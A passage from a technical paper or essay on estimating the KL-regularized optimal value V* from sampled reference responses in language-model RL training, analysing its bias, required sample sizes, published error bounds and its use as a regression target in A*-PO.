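The expansion works well at $\beta = 0.5$ and above. At $\beta = 0.2$ the true bias is nearly twice the predicted bias. As $\beta$ decreases further, the predicted bias starts to shrink while the true bias keeps growing, and at $\beta = 0.001$ the prediction is too small by a factor of more than 700.

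The failure comes from samples with no correct response, which make up 43% of samples here at every $\beta$. These samples give $\hat Z = 1$. At $\beta = 0.001$ the true $Z$ is about $0.1 \times e^{1000}$, so the relative error $\delta$ is almost exactly −1. The logarithm of $\hat Z/Z$ is then about −998, but the expansion approximates it as $\delta - \delta^2/2 = -1.5$. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives an actual error of almost 1 in magnitude, compared with 0.0015 from the expansion.

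The predicted random error is just as far off. At $\beta = 0.001$, the formula $\beta\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$ gives a standard deviation of 0.001, but the actual standard deviation is about 0.49, because the estimate is 0 for 43% of samples and at least 0.998 for the others.

The two limits, many samples and small $\beta$, do not commute in the way the expansion suggests. For a 0/1 reward, the chi-squared divergence never exceeds $(1-p)/p$. With $\beta$ fixed and $N$ far above $1/p$, the size of the bias is therefore at most about

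$$\frac{\beta(1-p)}{2Np},$$

which vanishes as $\beta$ goes to zero. With $N$ fixed, the bias instead tends to $-(1-p)^N$, which does not depend on $\beta$ at all. Both results are correct, but the expansion assumes that $N$ is already so large that samples without a correct response contribute nothing noticeable. How large that is depends on $\beta$. With $N = 64$ and $p = 0.1$, a sample contains 6.4 correct responses on average, and the chance of none is only 0.0012. At $\beta = 0.001$ that small chance still contributes about 17 times as much bias as the expansion predicts.

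An error bound in Brantley and colleagues' paper has the same problem. If every prompt has a success rate of at least $v$, they bound the error of a single estimate by

$$|\hat V - V^*| \le \beta \min\left\{e^{1/\beta} - 1,\; \frac{1}{v}\right\} |\hat p - p|,$$

where $\hat p$ is the observed fraction of correct responses. The proof uses the slope of $V^*$ as a function of the success rate. At a success rate $u$ that slope is at most $\beta/u$, but the relevant $u$ lies somewhere between $\hat p$ and $p$, and so it can be far below $v$. Take $p = v = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.001$, and suppose no sampled response is correct. The bound allows an error of 0.001 and the actual error is 0.998. The version with $e^{1/\beta} - 1$ is valid for every sample, and at $\beta = 0.5$ it is the smaller of the two whenever $v$ is below about 0.16. The gap in the proof therefore matters little at the coefficient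 they use for estimation, but the bound gives no reassurance about small ones.

Brantley and colleagues estimate $V^*$ with $\beta = 0.5$, and Ritter and colleagues with $\beta = 1$, but both then train with $\beta = 0.001$. Brantley and colleagues say they chose the larger value to make the estimate smoother. On this prompt, these larger values also cut the bias from 0.43 to 0.04 or less, but the result estimates the optimal value for a different coefficient.

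### Rescaling the reward

The tilted distribution depends on the reward only through $r/\beta$, so multiplying every reward by a constant $\alpha$ with $\beta$ fixed has the same effect on it as dividing $\beta$ by $\alpha$. Multiplying both by $\alpha$ multiplies $V^*$ and $\hat V$ by $\alpha$. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) give the practical rule that $\beta$ should be multiplied by the same factor as the reward to preserve the balance between reward and regularization.

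A developer can easily break this rule by accident, for example by scoring wrong answers −1 instead of 0 while keeping $\beta = 0.5$. The gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers is then 2, so the estimator behaves as it would at $\beta = 0.25$ with a 0/1 reward. On the prompt with $p = 0.1$ and eight samples, $V^*$ is −0.075 and the mean of $\hat V$ is −0.352. Doubling the reward scale makes the bias almost seven times as large, taking it from −0.040 to −0.277. Scoring answers 0 or 100 would be much worse, equivalent to $\beta = 0.005$ with a 0/1 reward.

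Adding a constant to every reward raises $V^*$ and $\hat V$ by that constant, so the bias doesn't change. In the example above, the larger bias comes entirely from the wider gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers.

Whether a value of $\beta$ is large or small therefore depends on the spread of the rewards. A coefficient of 0.1 is small if the reward model's scores on a prompt have a standard deviation of 1, but large if the standard deviation is 0.01.

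### One over-scored response

Learned reward models make mistakes, and a small $\beta$ magnifies the ones that are too generous. To see how much, differentiate $\hat V$ with respect to one response's reward:

$$\frac{\partial \hat V}{\partial r_i} = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_{j=1}^N e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

The right-hand side is the response's share of the total weight. In a plain average of eight responses, each has a share of one eighth, but in $\hat V$ a response's share grows with its score, so high-scoring responses have larger shares.

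In an invented example, seven of eight responses have scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. The eighth deserves 0.4, but the reward model gives it 2.0, perhaps because it is long and sounds confident.

| β | $\hat V$ with the correct score | $\hat V$ with the wrong score | Wrong score's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.375 | 0.575 | 12.5% |
| 1 | 0.380 | 0.788 | 42% |
| 0.1 | 0.415 | 1.792 | over 99.99% |
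| 0.01 | 0.486 | 1.979 | over 99.99% |

At $\beta = 0.1$, the other seven responses now have almost no effect on the estimate. Setting all their scores to zero would leave it at 1.792, which is the wrong score minus $\beta \ln 8$. The optimal advantage of the two best ordinary responses falls from +0.085 to −1.292.

This error is upward and has a different cause from the downward bias due to the logarithm. $V^*$ is defined by the scores the reward model actually gives, including its mistakes. Suppose one in a thousand of the reference policy's responses is like the eighth, and the rest are like the other seven. At $\beta = 0.1$ the optimal value is then 1.31, almost all of it due to the mistakes. More than 99% of samples of eight contain no such response and give an estimate of around 0.4, which is far below $V^*$ but close to what the optimal value would be if the scores were right. Taking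 more samples would bring the estimate closer to 1.31 and further from the value a developer wants. The same mistake does less harm with a 0/1 reward, because a checker that wrongly accepts an answer can only give it a 1.

Rare high scores cause trouble even when they are accurate. Matrenok and colleagues point out that estimating $Z$ is especially hard when the rewards have a long right tail, as they do in their own experiments. They work out the case in which the reference policy's rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. For large $N$,

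$$\text{standard deviation of } \hat V \approx \frac{\beta}{\sqrt N}\sqrt{e^{\sigma^2/\beta^2} - 1}.$$

With $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the exponential is $e^{100}$, so a usable estimate would require about $10^{43}$ samples per prompt. (They round $e^{100}$ to $10^{40}$, which makes no practical difference.)

That formula describes the noise in an impossibly large sample. With eight responses, the main problem is bias. For Gaussian rewards with mean 0, the optimal value is exactly $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is 5 here. $\hat V$ can never exceed the highest reward in the sample, which averages only 1.42 for eight draws, so the estimate is too low by about 3.6 or more on average. Its standard deviation is only about 0.6, so estimates from different samples would be fairly close to one another but all far from the true value.

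Even a much larger sample helps only to a limited extent. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the tilted distribution for learned reward models by reweighting 8,192 reference responses per prompt, a thousand times as many as Brantley and colleagues use. The highest of 8,192 Gaussian draws averages about 3.8, still below 5. The optimal policy in this example would have an average reward of 10, ten standard deviations above the reference policy's. Real reward scores may not follow a Gaussian curve that far out, so at such a small coefficient $V^*$ depends on responses that nobody has sampled.

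## How many samples are needed

The number of samples needed ranges from eight or fewer for some prompts to far more than 8,192 for others. It depends mainly on how far the tilted distribution $\pi^*$ is from the reference policy, and it grows roughly as the exponential of the KL divergence between them.

### The exponential law

Divide the sample average $\hat Z$ by the true partition function $Z$. The result is an average of probability ratios over the $N$ reference responses:

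$$\frac{\hat Z}{Z} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \rho(y_i), \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Since $\hat V - V^* = \beta \ln(\hat Z/Z)$, the estimate is accurate when this average is close to 1. Statisticians call the general technique importance sampling: draw from one distribution and weight each draw by a ratio like $\rho$ to learn about another distribution. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in many problems about $e^L$ samples are both necessary and sufficient, where

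$$L = \mathrm{KL}(\pi^* \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The theorem covers the average of any function under $\pi^*$. The hardest case is the constant function 1, which is the one needed here.

A typical response from $\pi^*$ is about $e^L$ times as probable under $\pi^*$ as under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Such responses account for nearly all of $Z$ but only about $e^{-L}$ of the responses drawn from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so far fewer than $e^L$ samples will usually include none of them.

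More precisely, let $Y$ be a response drawn from $\pi^*$. If $N = e^{L+t}$ for some $t \ge 0$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left|\frac{\hat Z}{Z} - 1\right| \le e^{-t/4} + 2\sqrt{\Pr(\ln\rho(Y) > L + t/2)},$$

and if $N = e^{L-t}$, then

$$\Pr\left(\hat Z \ge \tfrac{1}{2} Z\right) \le e^{-t/2} + 2\Pr(\ln\rho(Y) \le L - t/2).$$

The mean of $\ln\rho(Y)$ is $L$. Both bounds are useful only when the deviation of $\ln\rho(Y)$ from $L$ is usually small compared with $t$. If the typical deviation is $s$, the theorem implies that the required $\ln N$ differs from $L$ by at most a few multiples of $s$.

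One of Chatterjee and Diaconis's examples can be restated in terms of rewards. Suppose a program's reward is the number of unit tests it passes out of 100, and programs from the reference policy pass each test independently with probability 0.5. At $\beta = 1.18$, programs from the tilted distribution pass each test with probability 0.7. The divergence $L$ is 8.2, so the law gives a required sample size of about 3,700.

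The large-sample formula from earlier sections, with standard deviation $\beta\sqrt{\chi^2/N}$, suggests that $N$ must be much larger, well above the chi-squared divergence, which is about 2.8 million in this example. By Jensen's inequality, $e^L$ is never more than $1 + \chi^2$. The two can differ this much because extremely rare responses with enormous ratios inflate the variance, but most sets of $N$ samples contain none of these responses, and their absence has little effect on the estimate. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) notes that the mean squared error can be infinite while the average absolute error is moderate.

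### Right-or-wrong rewards

Taking the average of $\ln\rho$ under $\pi^*$ gives

$$L = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}[r(x,y)] - V^*(x)}{\beta}.$$

With a 0/1 reward and success rate $p$, the tilted distribution consists almost entirely of correct answers once $\beta$ is small. Each correct answer is then $1/p$ times as probable as under the reference policy, so $L$ approaches $\ln(1/p)$ and $e^L$ levels off at $1/p$. With Gaussian rewards it keeps growing, as the last column shows:

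| β | $e^L$, 0/1 reward with $p = 0.1$ | $e^L$, Gaussian rewards with σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 7.4 |
| 0.25 | 4.9 | 2,981 |
| 0.2 | 7.1 | 268,000 |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 5 × 10²¹ |

The law is unreliable for 0/1 rewards at intermediate coefficients, because $\ln\rho$ takes only two values and its mean may be far from both. For example, when $p = 0.01$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the tilted distribution gives a correct answer 60% of the time, and $\rho$ is 60 for a correct answer and 0.4 for a wrong one. The divergence $L$ is 2.09, so by the law about eight samples should be enough. But 92% of samples of eight contain no correct answer and give $\hat V = 0$. The mean estimate is 0.046, about a quarter of the true value of 0.181.

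Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found a condition that handles such cases. For a sequence of problems that become harder as $N$ grows, they prove that $\hat Z/Z$ converges to 1 if and only if $\rho(Y)/N$ converges to 0, with $Y$ again drawn from the target distribution. They state the result for estimating small probabilities of continuous variables, but their proof uses only the ratios, so it also applies to responses. This means $N$ must be much larger than any ratio that $\pi^*$ produces with noticeable probability, and in the example that ratio is 60, not 8.

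The same theorem covers the limit of small $\beta$, where $\hat Z/Z$ is nearly $\hat p/p$, the observed fraction of correct answers divided by the true success rate. Beh and colleagues show that direct sampling estimates a shrinking probability $p$ to within a small relative error exactly when $Np$ goes to infinity. So the number of samples $N$ must be well above $1/p$, however small $\beta$ is.

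$\hat V$ can be accurate even when $\hat Z$ is not. If the fraction of correct samples is half the true success rate $p$, $\hat V$ is too low by only $\beta\ln 2$, or 0.0007 at $\beta = 0.001$. The serious error comes from sampling no correct answers. A 95% chance of at least one correct answer requires about $3/p$ samples (exactly 29 for $p = 0.1$ and 299 for $p = 0.01$).

At large $\beta$, prompts with low success rates need few samples for a different reason. $V^*$ is itself close to zero when $\beta$ is well above about $1/\ln(1/p)$, the point at which correct answers make up half of $Z$. For $p = 0.01$, that point is 0.22, and at $\beta = 0.5$ an estimate of zero is too low by only 0.031.

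### Gaussian rewards

Suppose instead that the reference policy's rewards follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Multiplying the density by $e^{r/\beta}$ moves its mean up by $\sigma^2/\beta$ and leaves its width unchanged. The divergence between two Gaussians of equal width is the squared distance between their means divided by $2\sigma^2$, so

$$L = \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta^2}, \qquad N \approx e^{\sigma^2/(2\beta^2)}.$$

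Halving $\beta$ raises the required number of samples to its fourth power. At $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the number is $e^8$, or about 3,000. For rewards with a standard deviation of 0.3, such as a 0/1 reward with $p = 0.1$, it reaches 3,000 at $\beta = 0.075$. At $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it is about $5 \times 10^{21}$ under the exponential law, compared with about $10^{43}$ under the variance formula, and both are impossible to draw in practice.

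The figure of 3,000 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Under the tilted distribution, $\ln\rho$ has a standard deviation of $\sigma/\beta = 4$, half its mean of 8, so the threshold is spread over several powers of ten. If $\mu = 0$, half of $Z$ comes from responses with rewards above 4, which the reference policy produces about three times in 100,000. A sample of 2,981 responses has only a 9% chance of containing any. In the other 91% of such samples, $\hat Z$ averages half of $Z$, and $\hat V$ is below the true value of 2 by at least $\beta \ln 2 = 0.17$ on average.

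The explicit bound in Chatterjee and Diaconis's theorem requires $t = 16$, or $N = e^{24}$ (about 26 billion) samples, to guarantee an average relative error in $\hat Z$ of 0.32 in this case. The variance formula guarantees the same accuracy with 90 million. Chatterjee and Diaconis say they did not try to make the error bounds tight, and the theorem is best used to locate the threshold.

Far below the threshold, the largest reward in the sample, $M$, contributes most of the sum, and $\hat V$ is close to its lower limit of $M - \beta\ln N$. The largest of $N$ Gaussian draws is roughly $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N}$ for large $N$, which gives

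$$\hat V \approx \mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln N} - \beta\ln N.$$

This is the low-temperature formula of the random energy model, which physicists use to study disordered magnets. The model's states have independent Gaussian energies, and below a critical temperature a few of the lowest-energy states dominate the partition function. The critical point is at $\ln N = \sigma^2/(2\beta^2)$, which is also the threshold from the exponential law. Substituting this value of $\ln N$ into the formula gives $\mu + \sigma^2/(2\beta)$, which is $V^*$.

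Below the threshold, the estimate improves very slowly. In the earlier example with $\sigma = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, where the optimal value is 5, eight samples give an average estimate of about 1.2 and 8,192 samples about 2.9, so a thousandfold increase in sampling removes less than half of the error. These figures use the actual average maximum because $\sqrt{2\ln N}$ is noticeably too large at these sample sizes.

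### The same estimate in physics

Physicists met this problem when they began to measure free energies by pulling on molecules. The free energy difference $\Delta F$ between a molecule's folded and stretched states is the least average work that stretching it can take. Real pulls are too fast to achieve that minimum, but Jarzynski's equality recovers it from the work $W$ done in repeated fast pulls:

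$$\Delta F = -k_BT \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-W/k_BT}\right].$$

Here $k_BT$ is the thermal energy, Boltzmann's constant times the temperature. Replacing $-W$ with the reward, $k_BT$ with $\beta$ and $-\Delta F$ with $V^*$ gives the formula for the optimal value. Rare pulls that take unusually little work correspond to rare high-reward responses.

*Work fluctuations, transient violations of the second law and free-energy recovery methods* examines how many pulls are needed to reduce the bias to $1\,k_BT$, which corresponds to an error of $\beta$ in $\hat V$. The number grows roughly exponentially with the dissipated work, which is the average work minus $\Delta F$. The fitted exponent is about 1.5 times the dissipated work in units of $k_BT$, so each additional $k_BT$ of dissipated work multiplies the number of pulls by about 4.5. This rule holds only when the dissipated work is modest.

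Dissipated work corresponds to $V^*$ minus the average reward, which is $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi^*)$. This divergence runs in the opposite direction from $L$, but the two are equal for Gaussian rewards. The bias in the pulling data shrinks as a power of the number of pulls, with an exponent that depends on the pulling speed, unlike the $1/N$ rate for large samples. *Phase transition in the Jarzynski estimator of free energy differences* (2011) studies how the estimate changes with the number of measurements and system size. The transition in its title is the physical counterpart of the threshold at $N = e^L$.

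### Checking a sample for convergence

Computing $L$ requires knowing $V^*$, so a developer can't use the law directly to choose $N$. The usual alternative is to estimate the error from the sample itself, for instance from the variance of the observed weights. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this check can be badly wrong. For any tolerance, there is a sample size by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below it, and that size doesn't depend on how far apart the two distributions are. In the unit-test example, they plotted the estimated standard deviation for samples of up to a million, and it stayed fairly small throughout, even at sizes where the actual error was large.

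They suggest looking at the largest weight's share of the total instead:

$$Q_N = \frac{\max_i \rho(y_i)}{\sum_{i=1}^N \rho(y_i)}.$$

The largest weight's share of the total, $Q_N$, can be computed from the weights $e^{r/\beta}$ alone because the unknown normalizing constant $Z$ cancels. One rule is to average $Q_N$ over repeated samples of size $N$ and accept $N$ if the average is below a threshold such as 0.01. Since $Q_N$ is at least $1/N$, $N$ must exceed 100 to pass at that threshold.

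With Gaussian rewards, this check detects the problem, because one response dominates the sum whenever $N$ is far too small. With 0/1 rewards, it fails in the case that matters most, when all eight responses are wrong. The responses then have equal weights, so the estimated variance is zero and the largest share is one eighth, the lowest possible. These values are the same whether the success rate is zero or 5%. Chatterjee and Diaconis give a similar counterexample, in which a single point has half the probability under the target distribution but is rarely drawn from the sampling distribution.

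### The guarantee for A\*-PO

A guarantee that holds before sampling would avoid this difficulty. Brantley and colleagues give one for their regression method, A\*-PO. Suppose the reference policy's success rate is at least $v_{\text{ref}}$ on every prompt in a training set $\mathcal{X}$. Their Lemma 5 states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta/2$, every prompt satisfies

$$|\hat V - V^*| \lesssim \beta\, c\, \sqrt{\frac{\ln(|\mathcal{X}|/\delta)}{N}}, \qquad c = \min\left\{\frac{1}{v_{\text{ref}}},\; e^{1/\beta} - 1\right\},$$

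where $\lesssim$ hides a constant factor.

The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of bounded draws falls from its mean, to bound the difference between $\hat p$ and $p$ on all prompts at once. It then multiplies this difference by a bound on the slope of $V^*$ in the success rate. As the previous section showed, the $1/v_{\text{ref}}$ version of the slope bound can fail when $\hat p$ is below $v_{\text{ref}}$.

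The $1/v_{\text{ref}}$ version therefore needs a minimum sample size. Brantley and colleagues suggest $v_{\text{ref}} = 0.05$ as reasonable, since a prompt with $p = 0.05$ has a better than 90% chance of at least one correct answer in 50 attempts. They use eight attempts, and all eight fail 66% of the time on such a prompt. When they do, the estimate at $\beta = 0.001$ is zero, while the true value is 0.997. Yet the lemma, with its constants filled in, bounds the error by 0.018 for the 7,500 prompts in their MATH training set and $\delta = 0.1$.

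If each of those prompts had a success rate of 0.05, about 230 samples per prompt would be needed for a 95% chance that every prompt has at least one success. In general, the minimum is of order $\ln(|\mathcal{X}|/\delta)/v_{\text{ref}}$. A few times this many samples is also enough to repair the proof. By a Chernoff bound, the observed fraction falls below half the true success rate with probability at most $e^{-Np/8}$. Once $N$ is large enough to rule this out on every prompt, the slope is at most $2\beta/v_{\text{ref}}$ and the lemma holds with a larger constant. In the MATH example, this takes about 1,900 samples per prompt.

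The gap does little damage to the paper's main theorem. That theorem bounds how far the trained policy's average reward falls short of the optimal policy's, and the contribution from estimating $V^*$ is of order

$$\left(\frac{\mathrm{DC}\,\ln(|\mathcal{X}|/\delta)}{v_{\text{ref}}^2\, N}\right)^{1/4}$$

when $1/v_{\text{ref}}$ is the smaller term. DC, the decoupling coefficient, measures the complexity of the set of policies that training can reach. The shortfall can never exceed 1, so the bound has content only when $N$ is above roughly $\mathrm{DC}\,\ln(|\mathcal{X}|/\delta)/v_{\text{ref}}^2$. If DC is at least 1, that is already of the order the repair requires or larger. The conclusion that a number of samples polynomial in $1/v_{\text{ref}}$ is enough still stands.

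The $e^{1/\beta} - 1$ version needs no minimum, but it is too weak to help at the settings used for estimation. With $\beta = 0.5$, $N = 8$ and the same 7,500 prompts, it allows an error of 2.8, though the error cannot exceed 1 because both $V^*$ and $\hat V$ lie between 0 and 1. The bound drops below 1 at 65 samples and reaches 0.1 at about 6,400. Actual errors are much smaller than the bound. For $p = 0.1$, the standard deviation of $\hat V$ with eight samples is 0.197.

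### Bounds on a real training set

Cheng and colleagues estimate $\ln Z$ from 24 responses per prompt at $\beta = 0.2$, and give both general bounds and calculations for their own data. Their reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in a readable format and 0 for anything else. The weights therefore lie between 1 and $e^5 \approx 148$, so the error in $\ln Z$ cannot exceed 5. The error in $\hat V$ is 0.2 times the error in $\ln Z$.

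For these rewards, their bias bound from earlier is $\mathrm{Var}(W)/(2N)$, where $W$ is the weight of one response. At the largest variance these rewards allow, the bound is 113, although the error can't exceed 5. Ignoring the small reward for format, the bound is below 5 only if the success rate is under about 1.1% or over 98.9%. Even there it is very loose. At a success rate of 99%, the bound is 4.5 but the true bias is about 0.0002, because the bound uses 1 in place of $Z^2$, which is more than 20,000.

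Their second bound uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error on all prompts simultaneously:

$$|\ln\hat Z - \ln Z| \le \ln\left(1 + (e^{1/\beta} - 1)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2m/\delta)}{2N}}\right),$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts and $\delta$ the probability of failure. For their 16,254 prompts and $\delta = 0.05$, it gives 4.37 out of a possible 5. For a single prompt it gives 3.73. Reducing the simultaneous bound to 0.5 would take about 350,000 samples per prompt. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the range of the weights and ignores what the sample contains, which makes it a poor tool when the range is 1 to 148.

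Cheng and colleagues obtain much tighter bounds by using the observed rewards. With three possible rewards, the counts in a sample follow a trinomial distribution, whose probabilities a computer can calculate exactly. For each prompt, they find the smallest and largest $Z$ consistent with the observed $\hat Z$, allowing a 2.5% chance of error on each side. The larger distance from $\ln\hat Z$ to the logarithm of either value is then a 95% bound on the error for that prompt. Their reference policy is Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, and the table groups the 16,254 mathematics prompts by how many of the model's 24 responses to each prompt were correct.

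| Correct out of 24 | Share of prompts | Mean bound, $N = 8$ | $N = 16$ | $N = 24$ | $N = 32$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 36.7% | 3.91 | 3.30 | 2.92 | 2.68 |
| 2–5 | 19.4% | 2.67 | 1.72 | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| 6–11 | 5.8% | 1.63 | 0.96 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 12–23 | 19.1% | 0.71 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| 24 | 19.0% | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| All prompts | 100% | 2.27 | 1.72 | 1.46 | 1.30 |

In reward units, the mean bound over all prompts is 0.45 with eight samples and 0.29 with 24. The bound is much larger for hard prompts than for easy ones. With 24 samples, it is 0.03 when every response is correct and 0.58 when at most one is. More than a third of the prompts are in the second group.

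A short calculation reproduces the extreme cases. If all 24 responses are correct, the true success rate could plausibly be as low as 86%, because $0.86^{24}$ is about 2.5%. That would lower $\ln Z$ by only 0.15. If all 24 responses to a hard prompt earn zero reward, the true success rate could likewise be as high as 14%. $Z$ would then be 22 instead of 1, which would raise $\ln Z$ by 3.09. The same 14-point uncertainty changes $\ln Z$ about 20 times as much on the hard prompt because the logarithm is steepest where $Z$ is smallest.

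For hard prompts, the bound falls slowly as the number of samples grows. Going from 24 to 32 responses lowers the mean bound in the hardest group from 2.92 to 2.68. If every response to a prompt gets zero reward, it takes 315 responses for the bound to fall to 1, or 0.2 in reward units.

These are 95% limits, and the typical error is smaller. A prompt with 24 failures may have a success rate of zero, in which case $\hat V$ is exact. The guarantee also applies to each prompt before anyone has seen its responses, not to the groups in the table, which Cheng and colleagues formed based on the results. Still, the bounds show that 24 failures leave $V^*$ highly uncertain at this coefficient.

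### Truncated sampling

More samples cannot correct for drawing them from the wrong distribution. Text generation software often uses top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable next tokens, just enough of them to reach a chosen total probability such as 0.95, and discards the rest. (The p in the name has nothing to do with the success rate.) The responses then come from a different distribution, $\nu$, and as $N$ grows the estimate converges to

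$$V_\nu = \beta\ln\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\nu}\left[e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\right]$$

instead of $V^*$. Cheng and colleagues split the error into two parts: the sampling error around $V_\nu$, which vanishes with more samples, and the difference $V_\nu - V^*$, which does not.

The difference can have either sign. If the discarded tokens are mostly mistakes, truncation might raise the success rate on a prompt from 10% to 15%. At $\beta = 0.2$, the estimate then converges to 0.628, while the true value is 0.551. The total bias can therefore be positive, even though the logarithm's contribution to it is always negative. Truncation can also remove an unusual first step that the correct solution requires. In that case, a prompt with a 1% success rate has a true value of 0.181, but the estimate is zero at every sample size.

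Cheng and colleagues bound the difference using the total variation distance between $\nu$ and the reference policy, which here is the probability that a response sampled without truncation contains at least one token that truncation would discard. They warn that a threshold of 0.95 does not make this distance 0.05. Truncation applies at every token, so the probability grows with the length of the response. If each token sampled from the reference policy has an independent 0.5% chance of being one that truncation would discard, 92% of 500-token responses contain at least one. At $\beta = 0.2$, the bound on the difference in $\ln Z$ is then 4.9, and the largest possible difference is 5.

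If $\nu$ were treated as the reference policy throughout, $V_\nu$ would be the correct value, but the KL penalty would be infinite for any policy that can produce a discarded token. It is simpler to turn truncation off when estimating $V^*$. Cheng and colleagues sample reference responses at temperature 1 without truncation, and use a top-p threshold of 0.95 only for responses they collect later in training. Those later responses are not used to compute $\hat Z$, and the regression target for a response does not depend on which policy produced it.

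## Using the estimate as a regression target

When a training method uses $\hat V$ in its regression target, an error in $\hat V$ for a prompt shifts the targets of all responses to that prompt by the same amount. The effect depends mostly on which policy generated the training responses. If the current policy generated them, the error cancels in the average update and affects only the update's noise, but if another policy did, the error changes the policy that training converges to.

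### The A\*-PO algorithm

A\*-PO, the method of Brantley and colleagues, computes all its value estimates before training starts:

1. For each training prompt, draw $N = 8$ responses from the reference policy, score them, and store $\hat V(x)$. Optionally, drop the prompts on which all eight responses are wrong.
2. Take a batch of prompts, draw one response to each from the current policy $\pi_t$, and score it.
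3. Take a small number of gradient steps on the squared loss below, starting from $\pi_t$.
4. Return to step 2 with the updated policy. The reference policy and the stored values never change.

The loss is

$$\ell_t(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi_t}\left[\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - \hat V(x)\big)\right)^2\right].$$

The loss fits the log-ratio to the estimated optimal advantage, and the log-ratio term is the only safeguard against large changes to the policy. Unlike GRPO, A\*-PO does not clip its updates or rescale rewards within a group of responses.

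### Why the data source does not matter when the value is exact

Suppose $\hat V = V^*$. The optimal advantage equals $\beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the quantity inside the square becomes

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \big(r(x,y) - V^*(x)\big) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}.$$

For $\pi = \pi^*$ this is zero on every response. Its mean square is therefore zero, the lowest possible value, under any distribution of responses. So $\pi^*$ minimizes the mean square whether the responses are old, come from another model or were written by people.

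If the data omit some responses, policies other than $\pi^*$ may also reach zero loss. For example, if a prompt's data contain every wrong answer but no correct ones, the loss determines how much probability is left for the correct answers but not how the policy should divide it among them. Cheng and colleagues prove that $\pi^*$ is the only minimizer, on the prompts that count in the objective, when the data can include every response that $\pi^*$ can produce and the model can represent $\pi^*$. Zhang gives the same two conditions for a version that works on single actions and uses a lagged copy of the model as its reference. If the model cannot represent $\pi^*$, the data distribution determines which responses it fits best.

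An exact value is also necessary for a broad class of methods. Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026), in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient*, study updates that apply the usual policy-gradient formula to responses from a different policy $\mu$. They prove that, with a KL penalty, training can remain at $\pi^*$ only if the baseline, a response-independent number subtracted from the reward, equals $V^*$, or if the update weights each response in proportion to $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\mu(y \mid x)$ once the policy reaches $\pi^*$. The variance of such weights typically grows exponentially with response length. The gradient of the A\*-PO loss has the form they study, with $\hat V$ as the baseline.

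### Targets that do not sum to one

Write $\varepsilon = \hat V - V^*$ for the error on one prompt. The loss now asks for $\pi(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \hat V)/\beta}$, and the sum of these requested probabilities is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - \hat V(x))/\beta} = \frac{Z}{\hat Z} = e^{-\varepsilon/\beta}.$$

A policy's probabilities sum to 1, so no policy can match all the targets unless $\varepsilon = 0$. Take the prompt with $p = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, where $Z = 1.639$. If all eight reference responses are wrong, $\hat V = 0$. The targets then keep the total probability of wrong answers at 0.9 and raise that of correct answers from 0.1 to 0.739, for a sum of 1.639. With one correct response in eight, the target probabilities sum to 0.911, and with two they sum to 0.631.

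For a general policy, the quantity inside the square is $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi^*) + \varepsilon$. At $\pi^*$, it equals $\varepsilon$ for every response, so the loss is $\varepsilon^2$ instead of zero.

### On-policy, the error cancels on average

Let $\pi_\theta$ be the policy with parameters $\theta$, and suppose that it has just written the training responses itself. The gradient of the loss on one prompt, treating those responses as fixed data, is

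$$\nabla_\theta \ell = 2\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)} + \varepsilon\right) \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

The vector $\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the score function. Its average over the policy's own responses is zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

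Since $\varepsilon$ is the same for every response to the prompt, its whole contribution vanishes. The part that remains is

$$2\beta^2\, \nabla_\theta \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi^*) = -2\beta\, \nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta),$$

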